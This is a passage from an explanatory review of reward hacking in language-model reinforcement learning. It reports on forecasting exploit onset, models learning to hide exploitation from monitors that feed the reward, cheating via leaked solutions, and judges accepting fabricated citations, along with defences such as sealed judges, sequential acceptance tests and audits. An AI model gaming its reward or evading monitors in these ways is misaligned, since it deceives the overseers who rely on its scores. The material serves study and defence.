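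For every programming problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that the policy solves it, exploits the loophole, or does something else. Each simulated step draws answers from these probabilities, compares their rewards within each group as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities for all the problems. SimHack estimates the size of these adjustments from real training runs of a smaller model. It starts from the larger model's answers before training and repeats the simulation 100 times to get a range of steps at which exploitation is likely to begin.

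SimHack learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, then predicted the median onset of exploitation for eight ways of training a 4-billion-parameter one, with an average error of 11.3%. Predictions from five real runs of the larger model had an average error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs. Both methods had zero error in one of the eight cases, probably because exploitation never became dominant before training ended. Excluding that case, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

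Deng and colleagues used the simulator's forecasts to choose the order of training problems. The four orders they selected delayed the onset of exploitation by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems and sampling more answers per problem each made exploitation start earlier. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always reach onset sooner, so the initial rate alone is a poor predictor.

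The ten smaller runs took about 133 GPU-hours, as much as two or three runs of the larger model. SimHack also requires sampling 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems before training, so it is most worthwhile for a developer comparing many training plans. It only works if the developer already has a detector for the exploit, and a program could identify both loopholes in the study. The results don't show that SimHack could forecast the spread of persuasive wrong answers.

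### When a signal becomes part of the reward

A developer with a good monitor may want to penalise whatever it flags. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers exploit the judge, and the monitor flags 18 of them along with 4 of the 80 honest answers. If the penalty is so heavy that training eliminates every flagged answer, 2 exploiting answers and 76 honest ones remain.

If the remaining exploits still score 0.3 higher with the judge than honest answers do, and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies their odds relative to honest answers by e³, or about 20. They end up as about 35% of all answers, and the monitor flags none of them. Without the monitor, exploits would have reached 83%, so the monitor did reduce exploitation. But the share of flagged answers fell from 22% to zero while the share of exploiting answers rose from 20% to 35%, so the flag rate no longer indicates how common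 exploitation is.

Deng and colleagues warn that models can learn to hide exploitation when a monitor contributes to the reward. Zhou's panel of three judges likewise accepted far more wrong answers once its judgments were used as the reward.

Some signals are more reliable because the policy has little influence over them. Zhou had a separate Qwen judge solve each problem without seeing the Gemma policy's answer, and rewarded the policy only if the two answers matched. The pass rate stayed in line with true accuracy in all three runs. On answers from two of the earlier runs that showed proxy exploitation, the same judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it could see them, but at most 1% when it solved the problems without seeing them.

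Hidden states can also help during training. Huang and colleagues gave the reward model access to the policy's hidden states and retrained a small part of it at every step. With GRPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.7% to 25.8%. Without the retraining, the win rate fell to 17.4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their monitor to guide training, and cheating stayed near zero even when training lasted twice as long as before. More answers also passed the held-out tests honestly. But after such training, a developer needs a different check to detect whether exploitation has returned in a form the monitor misses.

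### The signals side by side

The rows on KL divergence and diversity draw on the experiments in earlier sections.

| Signal | What it measures | What else moves it | Support found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | How highly the judge rates the answers | Real improvement, a more lenient judge | Rises in healthy and exploiting runs alike |
| Fall in the held-out score | Loss of real quality on the tested problems | Noise, overfitting, failed transfer | 99.3% caught and 1.5% false alarms, but only in simulation; no lead time |
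| Judge's false-positive rate on current answers | Share of wrong answers the judge accepts | Harder problems, changes in answer format | Rose in three exploiting Gemma runs and not in two clean ones; needs new labels |
| KL divergence | Distance from an earlier model | Real learning, additional training tasks | Jumped around the time of one collapse; no threshold fits all methods |
| Output diversity | How varied the answers are | Learning the only right answer | Also shrinks when an answer key supplies the reward |
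| Answer length | Number of tokens per answer | More reasoning, changes in format | Separated five Gemma runs, but moved the other way with Qwen |
| Hidden-state monitor | Resemblance to known kinds of exploit | Reasoning about an exploit without using it, changes in the policy's weights | Caught every labelled exploit, with 14 false alarms in 553 answers, for one model |
| Risk score before training | Share of answers that are wrong but accepted | Answer format, the judge's prompt | Ranks settings by severity, but cannot predict individual runs |
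| Model Collapse Step | How long a model withstands majority-vote training | Batch size, number of samples | Ranks seven models by their later gains from true answers |
| Simulated onset | When half the answers will exploit a known loophole | Chance differences between runs | Average error of 11.3% over eight training plans for one model |

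## How should a training round be accepted or rolled back?

At the end of each round, a developer either keeps the new policy or rolls back to the previous one. A kept policy generates the answers for the next round, so wrongly keeping one affects every round that follows. A wrong rollback usually does less harm, because the developer still has the previous policy and loses only one round of training. But the losses add up if the developer keeps rejecting small improvements.

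*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang et al.) presents SealedLoop, a framework for deciding whether to accept a training round. The loop trains a new policy using its own judge. A second, sealed judge then scores the old and new policies on conditions hidden from training. Its scores alone determine which policy is kept, and the loop receives only that decision. In the simulations, the sealed judge used the simulator's true score, which made it a held-out reference. The paper's policies control robot arms and vehicles, but the method could work for any loop with a suitable held-out reference.

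### Two sources of a false gain

Suppose the loop's judge reports that a round raised the success rate by 10 points on the loop's own problems. An answer key for those problems shows a gain of only 3 points, and on the sealed problems the new policy is 1 point worse. The reported gain is therefore 11 points too high. Huang and colleagues split this difference into two parts:

judge error = reported gain − true gain on the loop's problems = 10 − 3 = 7 points

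transfer gap = true gain on the loop's problems − sealed gain = 3 − (−1) = 4 points.

The judge error is how much the judge–reference gap grew during the round. With a perfect judge, this error would be zero, but the measured gain would still be 3 points, so the developer would keep a policy that does worse on new problems.

No rule that uses only the loop's own data can detect the transfer gap. Huang and colleagues prove this with two cases in which the policies behave identically on that data. The new policy is better on every sealed condition in the first case and worse on every one in the second. The rule's input is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

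The robot-arm experiment shows judge error. The classifier that accepted 65 of 196 failures scored the final camera frames, where the gripper was still holding the object at the edge of the basket. A copy of the classifier frozen before the loop began also gave two of these failures scores of about 0.95, so retraining had not caused the weakness that the policy found.

The driving experiment shows a transfer gap between the loop's own evaluation scenes and new ones. The 15 policies, of which an error-free judge would have kept 8, all started from a publicly released model. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically rose by 0.053 on the loop's scenes but fell by 0.089 in Boston. They also fell by 0.045 on new recordings from the training cities, so about 70% of the gap between the loop's scenes and Boston appeared without a change of city.

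The two errors can also cancel out. In the main driving runs, the judge error averaged −0.05 because the loop's judge mostly underrated new policies, while the transfer gap averaged +0.04. So the average reported gain was close to the sealed gain, even though the judge was unreliable.

### A test that allows repeated looks

To compare two policies, the developer runs both on the same sealed conditions and records the difference in score on each. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes the developer chose the number of conditions in advance. If the developer instead checks the interval after every few results and stops once it excludes zero, they are more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real gain.

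*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) describes a solution based on betting, simple enough to work by hand. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and ignores problems that both policies solve or both fail. On each remaining problem, the developer bets half the current stake that the new policy solved it. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The developer keeps the new policy if the stake ever reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are ten wins and one loss.

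If the new policy is no better, each bet is fair at best, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the developer looks. This simple version misses small gains because the stake tends to shrink unless the new policy wins more than about 63% of the problems on which the two policies differ.

Huang and colleagues use a more flexible version in which the size of each bet depends on earlier results. The test places bets against every possible value of the average gain, and the values not yet ruled out form a confidence interval. The developer keeps the new policy once the whole interval is above zero and rejects it once the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise the test continues until its budget runs out, and the developer also rolls back if the result is still undecided.

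At the 5% level, each round has at most a 5% chance of keeping a policy with no real gain, provided the developer draws the test conditions independently of each other and of both policies. Otherwise, training could fit the new policy to these conditions, and it would pass because of a gain that exists only there. Huang and colleagues' draws were not fully independent, but in simulations of the robot-arm task, policies without a real gain passed at most 1.2% of the time.

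Limiting the chance of a wrong decision to 5% per round allows an average of one wrong decision over 20 rounds. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads a 5% limit over the whole run, with 3.0% for the first round, 0.8% for the second and 0.3% for the third.

The test establishes whether there was a gain but tends to overstate its size, because it stops when the results so far happen to look good. The developer should therefore estimate the size from a full set of conditions.

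### How well the decisions worked

Huang and colleagues tried the test on 76 pairs of driving policies that they had already scored on all the Boston scenes. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains, none of the 59 losses and none of the five pairs with almost no difference. The test drew its conditions from the same scenes that defined the real gains, so the result shows that the test can stop early with few mistakes, but not that the gains would carry over to another city.

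A developer who can commit to a sample size may not need the sequential test. An ordinary interval calculated once from 50 recordings found an average of 10.8 of the 12 gains and used 22% of the scenes, while the sequential test found 11.2 and used 53%. But when the researchers checked the ordinary interval after every ten recordings, it accepted 5.9% of comparisons that had no real gain, more than twice its nominal rate of 2.5%.

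Better decisions did not always produce a much better final policy. In a driving loop designed to improve, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the sealed test decided which candidates to accept, and to 0.649 when the loop's own judge did. The sealed test accepted all 11 initial improvements, while the loop's judge accepted one. But the sealed test left all 21 later candidates undecided, though most had small gains. A test using true scores on the loop's own scenes accepted more of them, and the score reached 0.689. In the robot-arm experiment, the final policies gained 18 points on average under the sealed judge and 21 under the loop's classifier.

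Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested similar decisions on a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, that rewrote its own system prompt. Each round produced eight new prompts. To qualify, a prompt had to gain at least 2 points on maths problems and lose no more than 2 on general-knowledge questions. No prompt qualified in 41 of the 48 rounds, so the right decision was usually to change nothing. The researchers replayed each round eight times with the problems in different orders. Their sequential test was right every time and needed 19% of the scores on average.

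By contrast, a rule that accepted a prompt after testing it on three maths problems and a small set of control questions wrongly accepted a prompt in 58% of the replays. When each rule ran its own loop with the same budget, the sequential test reached 92.4% on separate maths problems. Scoring every prompt on every problem reached only 86.5%, because the budget allowed a third as many rounds. The three-problem rule reached 80.3%, slightly below its starting point. These scores are averages over only three runs, and the loops changed the prompt, not the model's weights.

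### Why held-out data wears out

A held-out set can lose its value even if the policy never trains on it. If a developer keeps whichever policies do best on the same 100 problems, some will have scored well by luck. Later policies build on them, so the score gradually stops measuring performance on new problems.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that using a held-out set to select individual features can spoil it as a test of the final classifier. They gave random labels to 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random features, so there was nothing to learn, and split the items into a training set and a held-out set. They then selected features that happened to correlate with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

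Selecting versions by their score also inflates that score in language-model loops. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher on a reused set of problems. The final score overstated accuracy on unseen problems by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 problems, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

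*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a more extreme test, in which an agent used the same 20 examples to propose changes and to check them. Its apparent gain reached 24.4 points. On separate problems, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by round ten the agent was 2.2 points worse than at the start.

### Fresh draws, limited feedback and replacement

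The most direct remedy is to draw new problems for every decision. Huang and colleagues did this for the robot arm, where a simulator could supply thousands of starting conditions. Drawing new problems is much more expensive when people have to write them or rate the answers.

If the developer has to reuse a set, it helps to limit how much each decision reveals about it. Suppose a check has a probability β of misleading the developer about a policy chosen without knowledge of the set. Dwork and colleagues show that after the developer has learned k bits about the set, the probability is at most 2^k × β. A decision to keep or roll back a round reveals one bit. Ten such decisions have 1,024 possible outcomes, so a risk of one in a million grows to at most about one in a thousand.

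By the formulas in *VERSE* (2026), reporting only the score on 100 problems reveals up to 6.7 bits per round, while listing which problems changed from right to wrong or back reveals up to about 158 bits. The developer should therefore keep the individual results from any person or system that designs the next round.

Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, compares the training and held-out scores. If they roughly agree, it returns only a confirmation. If they disagree, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Each disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget is gone the developer needs a new held-out set.

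In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reveal only whether each round is accepted, and they require stronger evidence as the number of possible decision histories grows. With 2,000 problems, one new policy per round, and policies that differ on 10% of the problems, their formula gives a smallest reliably detectable gain of about 2.3 points in the first round and about 4.2 points in round 21, after two acceptances. A developer can use the formula to schedule the problem set's replacement for when the smallest detectable gain exceeds what a round usually achieves.

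In a test of the method, a language model proposed changes to a conventional classifier for 200 rounds. Under other rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. The method reduced this to zero, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

A developer can still use a retired set to train the policy or correct the judge. Scoring the current policy on both the old and new sets before switching helps, because one may be harder than the other.

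Reusing validation data is not always so damaging. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found only small differences between validation and holdout scores on eight datasets when research agents worked normally, but the agents overfitted when their instructions pushed them to exploit the validation data. Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested beat simply keeping any version with a higher score. This may be because a lucky version's inflated score makes it harder for later versions to replace it.

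Fresh problems are still useful for measuring progress. When Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 unused problems, the average overstatement disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Very small held-out sets can be misleading even when fresh. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that an agent improved by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper treats the similarity as evidence of a general improvement, but the held-out gain is a net change of only two cases.

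### How a large training run audits its judge

A policy can fail a sealed test without the result showing what went wrong, so developers also have to examine individual answers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such audits in the reinforcement learning of two large models. Training the larger one, with about a trillion parameters, cost $2.6 million. Each step used about 25,000 attempts at tasks, most of them in programming, where answers were graded mainly by running tests.

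Before training, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each programming task four times. An auditing agent then read the task, the tests, the reference solution and all four attempts, and independently judged which attempts were correct. If a wrong attempt had passed the tests, they might be too weak, and if a correct one had failed, they might be too strict. Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to find unstable ones.

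Another agent looked for ways to cheat, such as finding the solution in leftover files. Xiaomi removed the weaknesses the agent found and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit.

New shortcuts can still appear as the policy changes, so Xiaomi kept auditing attempts during training. For many programming tasks, a grading agent also compared the attempts with each other and gave zero reward to any that it confirmed had relied on a leaked or outside solution. The share of confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout the run.

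That share is low, but 2% of 25,000 attempts is 500 per step. The share also excludes any cheating that the grader missed, which training could favour because the grader influenced the reward. Tests with three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) that Xiaomi did not use in training give better evidence of real progress. With these, the average success rate on a software-engineering benchmark rose from about 50% to 66%.

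### One language-model round from start to finish

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer customers' questions about a software product, using a frozen language model as the judge. The first three rounds went well, and the developer now has to decide whether to keep the policy from round 4.

Before the round, the developer set aside new questions and fixed a rule for accepting the new policy. People will compare its answers with those of the round 3 policy, and the developer will keep the new policy only if the whole interval for its win rate is above 50%. The budget is 800 comparisons, about enough for an ordinary fixed-size test to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. On a separate set of questions, product experts will check 400 answers from each policy for correctness, and the judge will score the same answers.

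| Measure | Round 3 policy | Round 4 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 248 of 400 (62%) | 284 of 400 (71%) |
| Correct answers | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 198 of 220 (90%) | 202 of 220 (92%) |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 50 of 180 (28%) | 82 of 180 (46%) |
| Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Human win rate against round 3 | – | 404 of 800 (50.5%) |

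The judge's acceptance rate rose by 9 points, but 32 of the 36 additional answers it accepted were wrong. Discrimination fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.27, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

The human win rate is almost exactly 50%. An interval that allows for repeated looks at the data runs from about 45% to 56%, so the developer rolls back to the round 3 policy. A policy with a true win rate of 53% could easily produce this result, so the win rate alone doesn't show that round 4 achieved nothing. But the win rate, the unchanged accuracy and the judge's additional mistakes together make proxy exploitation the most likely explanation for the higher score.

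Rerunning round 4 with the same judge would probably reward the same mistakes, so the developer reads the 82 wrong answers that the judge accepted and finds that 50 cite help pages that do not exist. The developer could give the judge a list of the real pages, or have it write its own answer before it sees the policy's, if it can answer such questions reliably. The developer then tests the revised judge on new answers from both policies. The rejected policy is useful because it produces many answers of the kind the old judge wrongly accepted.

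If the revised judge does better, training restarts from the round 3 policy. The 400 expert-checked questions have now influenced the judge, so the developer replaces them before the next decision. The developer has learned only the outcome of one decision from the human comparison questions, so they could be reused with a stricter threshold, but new ones would be safer.

If the win rate had been 58%, with an interval from about 53% to 63%, the developer would have kept the round 4 policy. The developer would still have needed to fix the judge before round 5, because it was accepting almost half of that policy's wrong answers.
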